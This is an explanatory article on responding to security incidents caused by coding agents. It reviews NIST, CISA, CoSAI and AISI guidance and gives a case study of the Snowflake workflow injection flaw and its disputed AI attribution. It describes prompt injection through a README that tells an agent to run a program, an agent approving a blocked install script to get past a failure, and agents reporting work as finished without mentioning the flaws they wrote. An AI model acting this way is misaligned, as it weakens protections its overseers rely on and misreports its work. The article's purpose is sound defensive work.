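# Incident Response When a Coding Agent Introduces a Vulnerability or a Compromised Dependency

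## Coding agents and the normal handling of security incidents

A coding agent is an AI system that plans and carries out programming tasks by editing files, running commands and calling other tools. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are two examples. Incident response is the organised work of detecting a security incident, such as a break-in or a leak of customer data, limiting the damage, removing the cause and recovering. Organisations usually prepare for it with a playbook, a general plan for responding to one type of incident. Some also keep runbooks, which list the concrete steps in order. A coding agent can cause an incident by writing a flaw that attackers can exploit, by installing a malicious package, or by altering code that protects the system.

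Coding agents now write enough code to make the vulnerabilities and compromised dependencies they introduce an ordinary risk. *Octoverse* (2026), the annual summary of platform data from GitHub, the largest code-hosting site, reports that more than 40 per cent of the site's pull requests in September 2026 began as an agent's draft, up from 17 per cent in March. A pull request is a set of code changes that its author submits for review before anyone merges it into the project. According to Rojas (2026), in *GitHub's own data shows coding agents opened 110 million pull requests*, GitHub counted pull requests whose first draft came from an agent it could detect, not lines of code, and treats the result as a minimum.

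In *Agent or Human?*, Horikawa, Li and colleagues (2026) counted commits (single saved changes) that carry an agent's signature and got a much smaller figure, about 6 per cent of all commits in 1,226 open-source projects between June 2025 and August 2026. This is also a lower bound, because users can switch the signatures off and the count leaves out Codex. The samples differ as well, since GitHub's figure includes brand-new projects, while every project in the smaller sample dates from before April 2020.

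### One task, from prompt to merged code

Suppose a developer at an online shop asks a coding agent on a laptop to add a feature that lets customers download their invoices as PDFs. The agent first loads its agent configuration file, which gives it instructions, permissions or automatic commands. In this project the file contains one line, "run the tests before finishing".

A coding agent works in a loop. *SoK*, a survey of attacks on AI agents, divides this loop into planning, choosing a tool, executing it and updating the stored state (Dehghantanha, 2026). The loop repeats until the agent reaches the goal, uses up its budget or refuses. The language model only produces text, which other software turns into actions. Dehghantanha argues that, from a security point of view, the model is an untrusted code generator and its output should be checked before anything runs.

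The agent opens the files that handle orders. Unless somebody has restricted it, it can also open the file next to them that holds the database password. It has a shell, the command line through which the developer controls the machine, and commands there normally run with the developer's rights. Those rights give broad access. The software consultancy Thoughtworks says a developer's workstation holds source code, logged-in sessions, cloud credentials and connections to build and deployment systems, and for some developers those connections lead to production systems with sensitive data.

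To make PDFs, the agent fetches a package, a bundle of reusable code, from npm, the public registry for JavaScript. The package is now a dependency, meaning outside code that the project uses. The PDF package needs a second package to read fonts. Nobody at the shop chose the font package, which is called a transitive dependency because another dependency brought it in. The project's lockfile records the exact version of every installed package, such as 4.2.0 for the PDF package and 1.3.7 for the font package, so that the next laptop and the server get the same versions. If version 1.3.7 of the font package later turns out to be malicious, old copies of the lockfile show when the shop added it.

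The font package may also have an install script, a command that runs automatically when the package is installed. These scripts have legitimate uses, such as compiling a component for the machine, but a malicious one might copy the developer's cloud keys to an attacker's server before the shop has used the package. Until recently, npm ran install scripts by default. Version 12, released in July 2026, blocks them unless the project allows them (The Hacker News, *npm 12 Disables Install Scripts by Default to Reduce Supply Chain Risk*, 2026). Projects record these permissions in a file called package.json, according to GitHub's *Upcoming breaking changes for npm v12* (2026). The change only stops unapproved scripts from running automatically during installation. Teams on older versions still have the old default, malicious code can also run when the shop's own program loads the package, and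 an agent with a shell could run the approval command itself.

While working, the agent reads a lot of text written by strangers, such as package descriptions, error messages and bug reports. This exposes it to prompt injection, in which an attacker puts instructions in text that an AI system will read, so that the system follows them. In Dehghantanha's example, a user asks a coding assistant to find popular Python projects and set one up locally. One project's introductory file contains an instruction for the AI to download and run a program. If the assistant treats retrieved text as part of its instructions, it runs the program.

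When the tests pass, the agent opens a pull request. A colleague reads it and merges it, perhaps with a squash merge, which combines all the commits in the request into one. Khosravani and Mockus (2026) point out in *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* that squash merges erase the agent's attribution from the commit record, so an investigator may find no trace of the agent in the project's history. The session transcript, which records an agent's prompts, outputs, commands and tool results during one task, is better evidence if anyone kept it. There may be several transcripts, because developers run agents side by side, with one fixing a bug while another builds a feature, as Kumari describes in *AI coding boom puts pressure on infrastructure as platforms expand capacity*.

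After the merge, the build pipeline, often called CI/CD, automatically tests, builds and publishes the software. It consists of workflows, each of which is one automated job. For example, a workflow on GitHub Actions might start whenever somebody files a new issue. If the shop publishes its own packages, the pipeline can attach a provenance attestation, a signed statement identifying the source code and build process that produced the package. Pipelines need credentials to publish and deploy, so an edit to a workflow file can do more harm than an edit to the invoice page.

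### How responders handle a stolen password

Most organisations divide incident response into some version of six stages, and many use guidance from NIST, the US standards institute. A conventional case shows what each stage is for. An accounts clerk enters a password on a fake login page, and an attacker uses it an hour later.

During preparation, long before the incident, the company turned on its sign-in logs, decided who may disable an account outside office hours, and rehearsed its response. Detection and analysis begin when an alert shows the clerk's account signing in from another country. An analyst phones the clerk, who remembers the odd login page. The analyst then checks the logs and finds that the intruder opened the mailbox and a folder of supplier invoices.

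Containment means stopping an incident from doing further damage, before anyone removes its cause. The analyst disables the account and ends every open session, because an intruder who has already signed in may stay signed in after a password change. Eradication means removing the cause of the incident and everything it left behind. Here that includes credential rotation, which is revoking a password, key or token and replacing it with a new one. It also includes deleting a mailbox rule that the intruder set up to forward copies of incoming mail to an outside address, because the rule would keep working after a password change.

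In the recovery stage, the clerk gets the account back, colleagues check that nobody has altered a supplier's bank details, and the security team watches the account for a few weeks. The last stage is a review of why the fake page got past the filters and why the alert took hours to reach a person.

Much of this is easy because the incident centres on a person. The clerk has one account, can say what happened, and loses an afternoon's work when the analyst disables that account.

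### What sets off the response

Responders may have to act on a coding agent's work for any of three reasons, and they have to look in a different place for each one.

The agent may write a vulnerability. In March 2026 the security company DryRun had three agents each build two applications, one of them a browser game. All three wrote correct login checks for the game's ordinary web requests, but none applied those checks to its WebSocket, the channel that carries live play. Help Net Security's *AI coding agents keep repeating decade-old security mistakes* (2026) reported that 26 of the 30 pull requests contained at least one flaw. DryRun counted the flaws with a scanner it sells, and newer models have since replaced the ones it tested.

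More recent models do better but still often write insecure code. According to TechRadar's *AI-generated code is still frequently failing security checks*, in October 2026 the security company Veracode gave 18 models coding tasks in four languages, covering four types of flaw. It found insecure code in 38 per cent of cases, down from 44 per cent. This figure also comes from a vendor. Veracode's *LLMs Are Getting Smarter, But Not Safer* (2026), which covers the July round, explains that the tests used bare models with no security instructions, so the rate may differ for an agent that can run tests and revise its work.

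An experiment at ETH Zurich shows responders that some of the flaws come from agents following insecure code already in the project. Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases*, took 20 places in real C and C++ projects where a memory-safety flaw had once existed, removed the code, and asked agents to write it again. Each task came in two versions, identical except that similar code elsewhere in the project was mostly secure in one and mostly insecure in the other. The researchers then built the program and fed it an input known to trigger the old flaw. Across five models, the share of secure results was on average 35.4 percentage points lower when the similar code was mostly insecure. For GPT-5.6 Sol, it fell from 91 to 42 per cent. A general reminder about security narrowed the gap but did not close it.

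These places were chosen because a flaw was possible and similar code was nearby, so the result does not give the rate of flaws in everyday work. It does matter for eradication, because a team that repairs the agent's new code but not the old code it copied leaves the pattern in place for the next task.

Detection also cannot depend on the agent reporting a flaw unprompted. Three of the five models never mentioned the flaw when they reported their work as finished, and the model that mentioned it most often did so in 11.8 per cent of the flawed cases. When Sun and colleagues asked three of the models to review what they had just written, the models identified the flaw about 70 per cent of the time. Asking for a review takes little effort and is worth doing, but a review that finds no flaw is weak evidence that the code is secure.

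An agent may instead install a compromised dependency. The harm can then begin on the developer's laptop before anyone reviews the pull request, and rejecting the request does not undo it. The exposure window runs from when a flaw or malicious package goes live until someone makes it harmless, and each hour can matter when the package is malicious. Thoughtworks cites research by the security firm Wiz on a group of attackers who broke into popular development tools; in each case, someone exploited the stolen credentials within hours.

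The remaining trigger is a change to security-critical code, which is code that protects something, such as login checks, permission rules, encryption or workflow files. Suppose an installation keeps failing because npm 12 has blocked a script. The agent approves the script, commits the new permission and reports success. The change adds no bug, and the package may be harmless, but everyone who installs the project now has weaker protection, and perhaps nobody decided to weaken it. Responders have to find out who approved the change and what it exposed while it was live.

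### What part the agent played

Responders learn from the trigger what went wrong in the software. They also need to know how the agent came to introduce the problem, because that determines what else they must clean up.

Sometimes the agent made the error itself, with no attacker involved at the start, as with the missing check on the WebSocket. Responders then repair the code, look for the same mistake elsewhere, and find out whether anyone exploited it in the meantime.

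If an attacker manipulated the agent, the agent's software worked as designed but on hostile input. Repairing the code is not enough, because the attacker's instructions may still be in a bug report or package description, and the next agent to read them may do the same thing.

An attacker can also tamper with the agent's own software. On 29 October 2026, the extension marketplace of the code editor Cursor offered malicious versions of the Claude Code extension for around 11 hours, potentially affecting up to 5,000 users. The malicious code gathered information about developers' machines and tried to install a backdoor for lasting remote access. Thoughtworks warns that uninstalling such an extension often leaves that access in place, and advises companies to prepare to wipe whole workstations and audit their code repositories and cloud accounts.

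An unfamiliar package in the lockfile might be the agent's own bad choice, the result of a line in a README, or the work of a tampered extension. These causes can look alike on the first day. The session transcript can often separate the first two, because it shows what the agent had read before it ran the install command. It is much weaker evidence for ruling out a tampered extension, which may have written the transcript itself, so investigators then need logs from outside the agent.

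## What existing incident playbooks assume

The response to the clerk's stolen password follows published guidance fairly closely. Governments and industry groups wrote most of that guidance with a human intruder in mind. Two newer documents cover AI systems, but none of the guidance, old or new, gives a procedure for a coding agent that writes a vulnerability or installs a malicious package. Responders to such an incident have to adapt the existing steps, so they need to know the assumptions behind them.

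### What the guidance tells responders to do

*Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), published as NIST Special Publication 800-61 Revision 3, replaced NIST's 2012 guide to incident response. The 2012 version treated a response as a cycle of phases that a separate team carried out. Incidents were fairly rare then, and a team usually finished within a day or two, whereas recovery now often takes weeks or months. The new guide therefore spreads the work across the six Functions of the Cybersecurity Framework, NIST's general scheme for managing security risk. Govern, Identify and Protect cover preparation, such as setting policy, listing what the organisation owns and putting safeguards in place. Detect, Respond and Recover cover the response itself. Teams feed lessons back into all six as they learn them,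 without waiting for the incident to end. In April 2026 this was still the newest revision on NIST's *Incident Response* page.

Most of the guide is a table of outcomes, each with a priority and sometimes a recommendation. Responders should establish the order of events, look for signs of compromise on machines beyond those first hit, and keep evidence with a record of where it came from. Organisations decide their own procedure for each outcome. Nelson and colleagues dropped detailed instructions because methods change too often and vary too much between organisations for one fixed document.

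CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, wrote its *Cybersecurity Incident & Vulnerability Response Playbooks* (2021) for civilian federal agencies, using the phases of NIST's 2012 incident handling guide. Responders declare the incident, work out its extent, preserve logs and disk images, and build a timeline. They contain it by isolating machines, blocking malicious traffic and rotating keys and passwords that the intruder may have. They should account for every route by which the intruder could return and collect all the evidence before they remove the malicious code and rebuild infected machines. If new signs of compromise turn up during containment, they go back to the analysis.

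The *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025), from the industry project Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), covers incidents in which the affected system is itself AI. It lists records that ordinary logging leaves out, including prompts, model outputs, retrieved documents and each tool call an agent makes. Under the framework, responders contain an agent by disabling its tools and tightening its permissions. The framework also adopts eight types of playbook from CACAO, a standard format for playbooks that people or software can carry out. Four cover the stages of an incident: detection, investigation, mitigation (limiting the damage without fully resolving the incident) and remediation (restoring the systems). The others cover notification, prevention, simulated attacks on one's own systems, and engagement (deceiving an intruder).

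The Japanese AI Safety Institute's *Approach Book for AI Incident Response* (2026) describes the AI Incident Response System (AI-IRS), a concept that contains no procedures. The book rates an AI system on observability, which is how far people can see what the system did and why, and controllability, which is how far they can stop one part of it without stopping the rest. A team that can stop an agent but can't see what it did will tend to shut down too much, and a team with no way to intervene can't contain a problem even if it sees it. For the longer term, the institute proposes an AI "incident judge" that would infer the cause and choose the smallest part to switch off.

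### One sample playbook, step by step

CoSAI's framework includes a sample playbook for prompt injection. It begins with software that scans user input, retrieved documents and the agent's configuration for known attack wording. If the scan finds nothing, the playbook ends there. Otherwise the next step depends on where the text came from:

- If a user typed it, responders suspend the session and a person reviews the prompts.
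- If it came from a web page or another retrieved document, they filter the document or check it more strictly.
- If it was in the agent's configuration, they take the agent offline and start a security review.

In all three routes, the security operations centre then receives an alert with a trace of the event, and an entry goes into the incident log.

Suppose a coding agent has read a README with a planted instruction and has already downloaded and run the attacker's program. The README is a retrieved document, so responders following the playbook filter it, send the alert and log the incident while the program is still running on the developer's laptop. The playbook does not require them to find out which commands the agent ran, what it installed, which credentials it could reach or whether it changed any code, though an analyst who reads the trace may well ask.

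The sample playbook suits a chatbot better than a coding agent. In CoSAI's matching case study, researchers used planted text to make ChatGPT give biased reviews and product recommendations, so the harm was in the answer and filtering the source dealt with most of it. The sample also omits copying evidence before containment, a step CoSAI recommends elsewhere in the framework. A team would have to correct the file before loading it into an automation tool, because its type, "incident-response", is not one of CACAO's eight playbook types, and it uses "decision" steps where CACAO has "if" and "switch".

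### Whether the guidance covers a coding agent

Neither of the two federal playbooks covers a flaw that a coding agent writes by mistake and that nobody has exploited yet. The incident playbook applies to confirmed malicious activity that is, or may turn out to be, a major incident. CISA gives incidents that seem to result only from unintentional behaviour as an example of what this playbook excludes. The vulnerability playbook applies to flaws that attackers are already exploiting. If an agent omits the login check on a WebSocket, there is no malice, and no exploitation until somebody finds the gap, so an agency would probably treat the flaw as an ordinary bug.

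NIST defines an incident more broadly, as anything that "actually or imminently jeopardizes" information or systems without lawful authority, or that violates security policy. A missing login check could count if the organisation's policy requires one on every route. For flaws in released software, though, Nelson and colleagues refer readers to NIST's separate guidance on secure development. They mention AI once, in a list of business risks to weigh during an incident.

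CoSAI's catalogue of AI incidents has no entry that closely fits an agent that adds a flaw or a bad package to somebody's project, though three are related. "Rogue agentic AI" fits loosely. It covers agents that take unexpected actions, and its example is an agent that closes a curtain when the user says thanks. The other two hardly fit. "Malicious code generation" covers people who deliberately use AI to write malware. "Dependency exploitation" covers attacks on the libraries that an AI system is built from, whereas the font package in the online shop's invoice feature is part of the shop's software.

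The guidance works best for a malicious package, because malware on a laptop needs much the same treatment whoever installed it. Nelson and colleagues' examples of incidents include an attacker compromising a vendor's software, which then reaches customers. CISA's steps for isolating a machine, copying its disk and rotating its keys all apply, but they do not help responders find out why the agent chose the package or whether another agent will choose it. NIST's row on preventing the installation of unauthorised software has medium priority and no recommendation of its own.

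Changes that weaken a protection are harder to catch. NIST recommends monitoring configurations for deviations from a security baseline. This would reveal that an agent had approved a blocked install script if the baseline includes the file that records such approvals. But CISA tells analysts to check whether suspicious activity was authorised, such as an administrator installing updates. An agent works with the developer's permissions, and a colleague may have merged its change, so an analyst who checks only for authorisation could close the case.

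The AI Safety Institute's definition of an AI incident could cover all three situations. It includes any AI behaviour that departs unexpectedly from safety standards by more than the organisation or society will tolerate. In the institute's hypothetical agent example, a warehouse planning agent reads a report containing a hidden instruction and ships an unauthorised order at night. The model's developer finds that the model behaved normally, the agent's supplier calls the command unexpected, and the customer never learns the cause. The example doesn't involve code, but a company that rents its coding agent from one firm and its model from another could end up in the same position.

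### Assumptions about finding out what happened

Together, the guidance and common practice depend on six assumptions that coding agents may break, though none of the documents lists them. Three concern the investigation.

Existing playbooks assume that responders can identify whoever is responsible and cut off their access. CISA describes containment as removing the adversary's access, and it has investigators ask which accounts the adversary holds and with what privileges. Nelson and colleagues list disabling breached accounts as part of eradication. With a coding agent, the account in the logs is usually the developer's. Disabling it stops the developer and any other agents working under the same account, but it may not stop an agent that runs in the build pipeline with a different credential. Responsibility may also be shared by several parties, such as a stranger who wrote a bug report,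 a model that followed it, and a developer who had switched off the approval prompts. Responders could more easily identify and disable an agent that had its own account, and CoSAI recommends recording whether a person or a machine performed each action.

Playbooks also assume that the evidence is in logs the organisation holds. Nelson and colleagues recommend constantly copying logs to a small number of servers, and CISA wants agencies to collect them centrally, though both recognise that outside providers may hold some of the evidence. CISA's table of useful logs lists email, web traffic, sign-ins, firewalls and events on each machine. These logs could show that a laptop ran an install command at 14:05, but not that the agent ran it because of a sentence in a README. That evidence is in the session transcript, which may exist only on the laptop or with the agent's vendor. A team that rebuilds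 the laptop before saving the transcript may destroy the only copy. Because storage is limited, CoSAI advises organisations to decide how long to keep such records at the time they design the system.

The assumption that a team can reproduce the failure comes from ordinary software practice, where a developer repeats the steps, sees the bug, fixes it and repeats the steps again. CoSAI keeps some of this practice by listing attempts to reproduce the attack among the checks after eradication. But it also warns that a model generally won't give exactly the same output twice for the same input, so it tells teams to preserve the raw output. The AI Safety Institute counts low reproducibility among the reasons root causes are hard to find.

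When a coding agent introduces a flaw, responders should separate the flaw from the decision that led to it. A missing login check stays in the code, where anyone can test for it repeatedly, but the agent may not leave the check out again when rerun. A few clean reruns are therefore poor evidence that the problem has gone. If an agent picks a malicious package in one run out of five, three fresh runs would all come out clean about half the time (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.51), and it would take 14 runs to bring the chance of all of them being clean below 5 per cent. These figures assume that the model, the configuration and everything the agent reads have stayed the same, but the registry may have deleted the package by the time responders rerun the agent.

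### Assumptions about stopping the damage and cleaning up

Many teams revoke credentials first and regard that as safe. Published guidance supports revoking early, but not the assumption that it is harmless. CISA lists rotating keys and service passwords among the main containment steps. In CoSAI's sample playbook for stolen cloud credentials, the first containment step is to isolate the affected server and disable its keys, in no set order. But CISA also warns that some adversaries watch the response and change their methods in reaction. Responders have to weigh the risk of alerting an intruder against the damage that waiting would allow.

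The order matters even if no attacker is watching, because a malicious package still running on the developer's laptop can steal the new token too. Isolating the laptop first prevents this but leaves the old token usable for a little longer. The assumption would fail more seriously if malicious code could detect the revocation and do damage in response.

Teams depart furthest from published guidance when they treat an incident as over once the malicious component is gone. This is an easy mistake with packages, because a developer can replace version 1.3.7 with a clean version in a minute and the lockfile then looks right. NIST and CISA both ask for much more than a corrected lockfile. Nelson and colleagues say eradication includes removing persistence mechanisms, which let an intruder stay or come back. They also warn that a superficial search of other possible targets may let the incident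 continue there unnoticed.

A careful team following the guidance may still look for persistence in the wrong places. CISA's examples of persistence are scheduled tasks, registry keys and programs that start automatically. An agent configuration file can also provide persistence, because the agent reloads the file's automatic commands in each session. CoSAI's prompt injection playbook includes a scan of the agent's configuration for attack wording, but a malicious command may look like any other command. CoSAI also advises clearing an affected model's memory, which matters for agents that carry notes from one session to the next.

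Finally, teams tend to treat one bad change as one flaw. They open a ticket, fix the code, test the fix and close the ticket. This is mostly habit, although the texts do little to correct it. Nelson and colleagues ask responders to look for systemic root causes and to identify every affected machine and service. That advice leads a team to look for the same flawed software on other servers, but it does not clearly lead them to check other code that the same agent wrote under the same instructions. The ETH Zurich result on copied insecure code is a reason to check that code too. If a shared configuration file or a bad example led to one missing login check, the team should examine every pull request influenced by the same file or example, including those in other projects.

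### The case for an annex

Much of this may be unfair to the general guidance, which is meant to be adapted. Nelson and colleagues call their priorities a starting point, encourage organisations to change them, and suggest that others could write versions for narrower audiences. They also accept that nobody can write a detailed procedure for every situation, and advise covering the most common ones. On this view, an organisation that uses coding agents needs a short annex to its existing playbook, listing where the session transcripts are, which credentials each agent can reach, how to stop an agent, and which configuration files to inspect.

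Both AI documents take this approach. CoSAI leaves general incident response to existing frameworks such as NIST's, and the AI Safety Institute describes AI-IRS as an extension of them. NIST was working on its own additions in January 2026. One of these, the Cyber AI Profile, calls for responders to analyse model logs and suspend a compromised AI system's autonomy, according to the institute. A company could add both steps in an annex without changing the rest of its plan.

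There is also a practical argument for covering agents in existing playbooks. The institute points out that people may not recognise an AI incident at the start. They often detect an ordinary security incident and connect it to an AI only after investigating. Responders who see a stolen cloud key will open the playbook for stolen keys, not a separate one for agents. If the stolen-key playbook included a check for whether an agent had access to the key, they would see it in time.

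However, an annex cannot help if the main playbook never starts, and under CISA's criteria an agent's accidental mistake would not start one. The organisation would have to change its definition of an incident, or send such flaws through its vulnerability process and make somebody responsible for checking what else the agent wrote. An annex also works badly if it contradicts the main text. Responders can consult a list of extra places to search at any point during the clean-up, but if revoking a credential can trigger damage, they need that warning in the containment step, before they revoke it. An annex is enough if real incidents only add places to search and records to keep, but organisations will have to rewrite the playbook itself if those incidents show that the usual steps are unsafe in their usual order.

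## The Snowflake workflow flaw: finding out who wrote the code

In June 2026, the cloud data company Snowflake fixed a serious flaw on the day it heard about it and replaced the exposed credential a day later. These were the usual steps in the usual order, and they worked. The trouble came in August, when the security firm that had found the flaw announced that an AI had written it, then had to retract that claim. The case is most useful for examining how responders can find out whether a coding agent wrote the faulty code, and how much of the response has to wait for the answer. Published guidance barely covers this problem.

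### From the unsafe commit to the published claim

The flaw was in a public GitHub repository for Snowflake's .NET connector, which lets programs built on Microsoft's .NET platform use Snowflake. Whenever someone opened an issue there, a workflow created a matching ticket in Jira, which Snowflake's staff use to track their work, so the workflow had access to a Jira token.

The unsafe version of this workflow dates from a commit of 25 August 2025, which GitHub attributes to a named Snowflake engineer, according to The Next Web's *GitHub disputes Wiz’s claim that Copilot Autofix wrote a Snowflake flaw* (2026). GitHub had published a warning about this pattern a month earlier. The commit stayed off the main branch for almost ten months. GitHub runs workflows triggered by new issues only from the main branch, so nobody could exploit the flaw until Snowflake merged a pull request titled "Update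 jira workflows" on 18 June 2026.

On 23 June, Red Agent, an automated AI tool from the security firm Wiz, found the flaw while scanning Snowflake's repositories under the company's vulnerability disclosure programme. *Wiz Red Agent Finds Its Way Into Snowflake’s Internal Jira* (Nagli, 2026) describes how the tool opened an issue with a specially written title, got a syntax error, worked out the cause and tried again. Within seconds it had the token, which could read Snowflake's Jira projects for engineering, security compliance and bug bounty reports. Wiz told Snowflake about the flaw that day, and Snowflake restored the safe version of the workflow within the same day. Snowflake rotated the token on 24 June, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Wiz AI Agent Finds Critical Snowflake GitHub Repo Flaw Advanced Security Missed*.

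Repairing the workflow did not disable the token Red Agent had already obtained, so a real attacker could have kept reading Jira until the token was rotated. Responders in this position need to check the workflow's logs up to the repair and the Jira logs up to the rotation. Snowflake examined its audit logs and matched every anomalous query to Wiz's test addresses. The Next Web notes that the logs are not public, so the conclusion that nobody else got in depends on the two companies' statements.

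Wiz published its account on 17 August.

### How an issue title became a command

A workflow file can contain placeholders, such as one for the title of a new issue. GitHub replaces each placeholder with the real value before the shell runs the script.

Suppose a customer opens an issue called "Driver won't connect". In the old workflow, GitHub put the title into an environment variable, a named value that a script can read as it runs. The shell treated the title as plain text, whatever characters it contained. The program jq then packed the text into a message for Jira.

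The rewritten workflow had the placeholder for the title inside the script, between single quotation marks. GitHub replaced the placeholder with the title before the shell read the script, so the shell would treat an apostrophe, such as the one in "won't", as the closing quotation mark and the rest of the title as part of the script. An innocent title would probably just cause an error, but a stranger could write one that made the machine run a command. The new script included a step to neutralise quotation marks, but by the time that step ran, the shell had already read the title as code.

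The workflow also had a guard condition that looked like a check on who could start it. The condition let the job run unless the pull request's author was a particular bot. But the event that GitHub creates for a new issue has no pull request, so the author's name was missing. Because a missing name is not equal to the bot's name, the condition was true for everyone. Even with the name present, it would have been a poor defence, since it excluded only one bot. Unblocked's *The Snowflake Copilot Autofix Incident* (2026), a post by a company that sells code review software, sensibly advises teams to test such conditions with the events that actually start the workflow.

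### How a co-author line misled Wiz

A Git commit can end with lines that name its co-authors. When Snowflake squash-merged the pull request, the resulting single commit listed "Copilot Autofix powered by AI" as a co-author. Copilot Autofix is a GitHub tool that suggests fixes for vulnerabilities found by code scans, as SC Media's *Wiz agent finds Snowflake repo flaw in code co-authored by GitHub Copilot* (2026) explains. Nagli took the line to mean that an AI "autofix" had created the flaw, and SC Media and others repeated this.

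The Hacker News then looked at the separate commits from before the squash. Copilot's commit had changed a different file, which Unblocked identifies as jira_close.yml. The unsafe lines were in jira_issue.yml and came from the engineer's August 2025 commit. The co-author line was correct that Copilot had contributed to the pull request, but it could not show who wrote any particular line of code.

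Squash merges can therefore lead investigators to miss an agent's involvement or overestimate it. Khosravani and Mockus found that squashing can erase an agent's attribution from the commit history. At Snowflake, the squash merge kept the attribution but applied it to every line in the pull request, including lines Copilot had never changed.

GitHub rejected Wiz's account after an internal review. According to The Next Web, GitHub said that a human wrote the contributions that led to the vulnerability, and that Copilot Autofix neither contributed to them nor reviewed them. Wiz revised its post the same evening, adding "It's unclear whether the code-change was AI-assisted." Its chief technology officer, Ami Luttwak, later accepted that Copilot had not created the flawed lines. He said in ITPro's *Wiz CTO speaks out amid confusion over Snowflake-GitHub Copilot flaw* that looking at a pull request's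 co-authors "is not enough".

Both sides have a commercial interest, since Google owns Wiz and Microsoft owns GitHub. GitHub's statement is good evidence about Copilot Autofix, because GitHub runs the tool and holds its logs, but it is weaker evidence that no AI was involved at all. GitHub may be unable to tell whether the engineer used another company's agent on a laptop or pasted in a chatbot's answer. Nobody has produced evidence that the engineer did either.

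### Whether Copilot checked the flawed lines

Wiz and GitHub still disagree about whether Copilot reviewed the unsafe code and passed it. Wiz's revised post says Copilot checked the merged pull request and found no problems. GitHub says Copilot Autofix never reviewed the code. The Next Web concludes that these statements cannot both be true and that only GitHub has the logs to settle the question.

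Some of the disagreement may come from confusion between products. Luttwak told ITPro that GitHub Advanced Security, GitHub's code scanning service, had scanned the specific lines and missed the flaw. According to SC Media, Copilot Autofix starts work after a scan has raised an alert. If the scan raised no alert about jira_issue.yml, Autofix had nothing to fix there, and both Luttwak's account of the scanner and GitHub's account of Autofix could be right. Wiz's broader claim that Copilot declared the change safe would still need evidence, because the absence of an alert is not an approval.

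Responders should record these roles separately because each calls for a different follow-up. If a scanner missed the flaw, the team should check whether its rules cover workflow files. If an AI reviewer approved the change, the team should look at what else that reviewer approved. The team needs to go through an agent's other code only if the agent wrote the flawed lines.

### Tracing the lines to their author

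Responders should first recover the commits from before the squash. GitHub keeps them with the pull request, so reporters with no special access could read Snowflake's. Responders should save copies, along with the review comments and scan results. If the developer rewrote the branch before the merge, earlier versions may survive only on the developer's laptop, so responders should copy the project folder, including its hidden Git data, before anyone wipes the machine.

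The next step is to trace the exact lines with git blame, which shows the commit that last changed each line of a file. On the main branch it leads only to the squash commit, so responders have to run it on the recovered branch. They should then read the change itself, because that commit may only have moved or re-indented the line.

Git blame also omits deleted lines. This matters in the Snowflake case because the change removed the safe handling of titles and added unsafe handling. `git log -L` lists the changes to a chosen range of lines in a file, including deletions. *Between the Commits* (2026), a study of a codebase written entirely by AI, uses this command to trace the origin and later changes of every block of code, but responders need it only for the few lines at fault.

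Checking for an AI signature should come after this tracing and cannot replace it. Georgia Tech SSLab's *Vibe Security Radar*, a public tracker of vulnerabilities introduced by AI-generated code, starts from the commit that fixed a flaw, uses git blame to find the commit that introduced it, and checks that commit for signs such as a co-author line or a bot's email address. On Snowflake's main branch, those steps would have led to the squash commit with its Copilot line, and to the same mistake Wiz made. To catch such errors, the project also has AI agents study the repository's history and judge whether AI-generated code contributed to the flaw. Infosecurity Magazine's *Security Researchers Sound the Alarm on Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code* reports that the project had confirmed 74 cases by March 2026. The project calls its figures a strict lower bound because some AI-assisted code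 leaves no trace in the commits.

Responders then have to match the commit to session transcripts and tool accounts. The name on a commit comes from the machine's Git settings, so an agent on a developer's laptop will often commit under the developer's name. Responders should look for a transcript of an agent making the same edit to the same file shortly before the commit, check which AI tools the developer's accounts were using that day, and ask the developer. A transcript containing the exact lines is strong evidence that the agent wrote them, but not finding one proves little unless the company can show that it kept every transcript.

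The ten-month gap between commit and merge makes it harder to find out who wrote the code. A company that deleted transcripts after 90 days would have lost any record of the August 2025 session long before the code went live. Storing the transcript with the pull request and starting the retention period at the merge would be safer. Researchers who use public data also face missing transcripts. *Between the Commits* points out that AIDev, a dataset of 932,791 pull requests by coding agents, contains no session transcripts.

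Finally, responders should write down a separate answer for each role, and enter "unknown" where the evidence stops. From the public evidence alone, the entries for Snowflake would be:

| Question | Evidence | Entry |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who committed the unsafe lines? | The original commit of 25 August 2025 | A named Snowflake engineer |
| Did an AI tool help to write them? | GitHub says a human wrote them; Wiz says it is unclear; no transcript is public | Unknown |
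| What did Copilot Autofix change? | Its own commit in the pull request | A different workflow file |
| Did a scanner examine the unsafe lines? | Wiz says GitHub Advanced Security did | Probably, on Wiz's word |
| Did Copilot Autofix review them? | Wiz and GitHub disagree; GitHub's logs are not public | Unknown |

Snowflake itself could probably fill in more of this, since it can question the engineer and search its own machines.

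### AI code under a human name

"Unknown" is a reasonable entry even when the commit has an engineer's name on it, because the name doesn't show how that person produced the code. *Debt Behind the AI Boom* (2026) reports that developers often mix AI-generated code with their own and do not always disclose it, which makes changes hard to attribute. Some agent commits also carry no signature, and Horikawa and colleagues study how to detect them. The engineer named on the commit is the person to ask about how the code was written.

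Investigators with no transcript might use software that recognises an agent's style. *Fingerprinting AI Coding Agents on GitHub* (2026) describes a classifier trained on 33,580 pull requests from five agents, using 41 features of the commits, the pull request and the code. Codex, for example, tended to write multi-line commit messages, and Claude Code's work stood out for its many conditional statements and comments. In identifying the agent, the classifier's F1 score, which combines how many of its answers were right with how many cases it caught, was 97.2 per cent.

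That result is impressive, but the classifier mainly had to identify which agent submitted a pull request, whereas an incident team needs to know whether an agent wrote a few lines inside a person's commit. The researchers believe their fingerprints can help with this too, but they leave testing on mixed pull requests to future work. A change to a workflow file also gives a classifier very little code to analyze. A match might justify asking the engineer again or searching harder for a transcript, but it is not enough to change "unknown" to "AI" in the incident record.

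### Which steps depend on the answer

Snowflake had repaired the workflow and rotated the token almost eight weeks before the public argument over Copilot began. Neither step depended on who wrote the code, because the shell would have run a stranger's commands and the stolen token would have worked whether a person or a model had written the script. Working out the exposure window and checking the logs for other intruders don't depend on authorship either. A team that delays any of these steps until it has settled who wrote the code gives an attacker more time.

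Responders can also immediately search other repositories for the same flaw. Unblocked names two free tools, zizmor and actionlint, that detect untrusted text pasted into workflow scripts. Running either across all of a company's repositories would find other copies of the Snowflake pattern, whoever wrote them.

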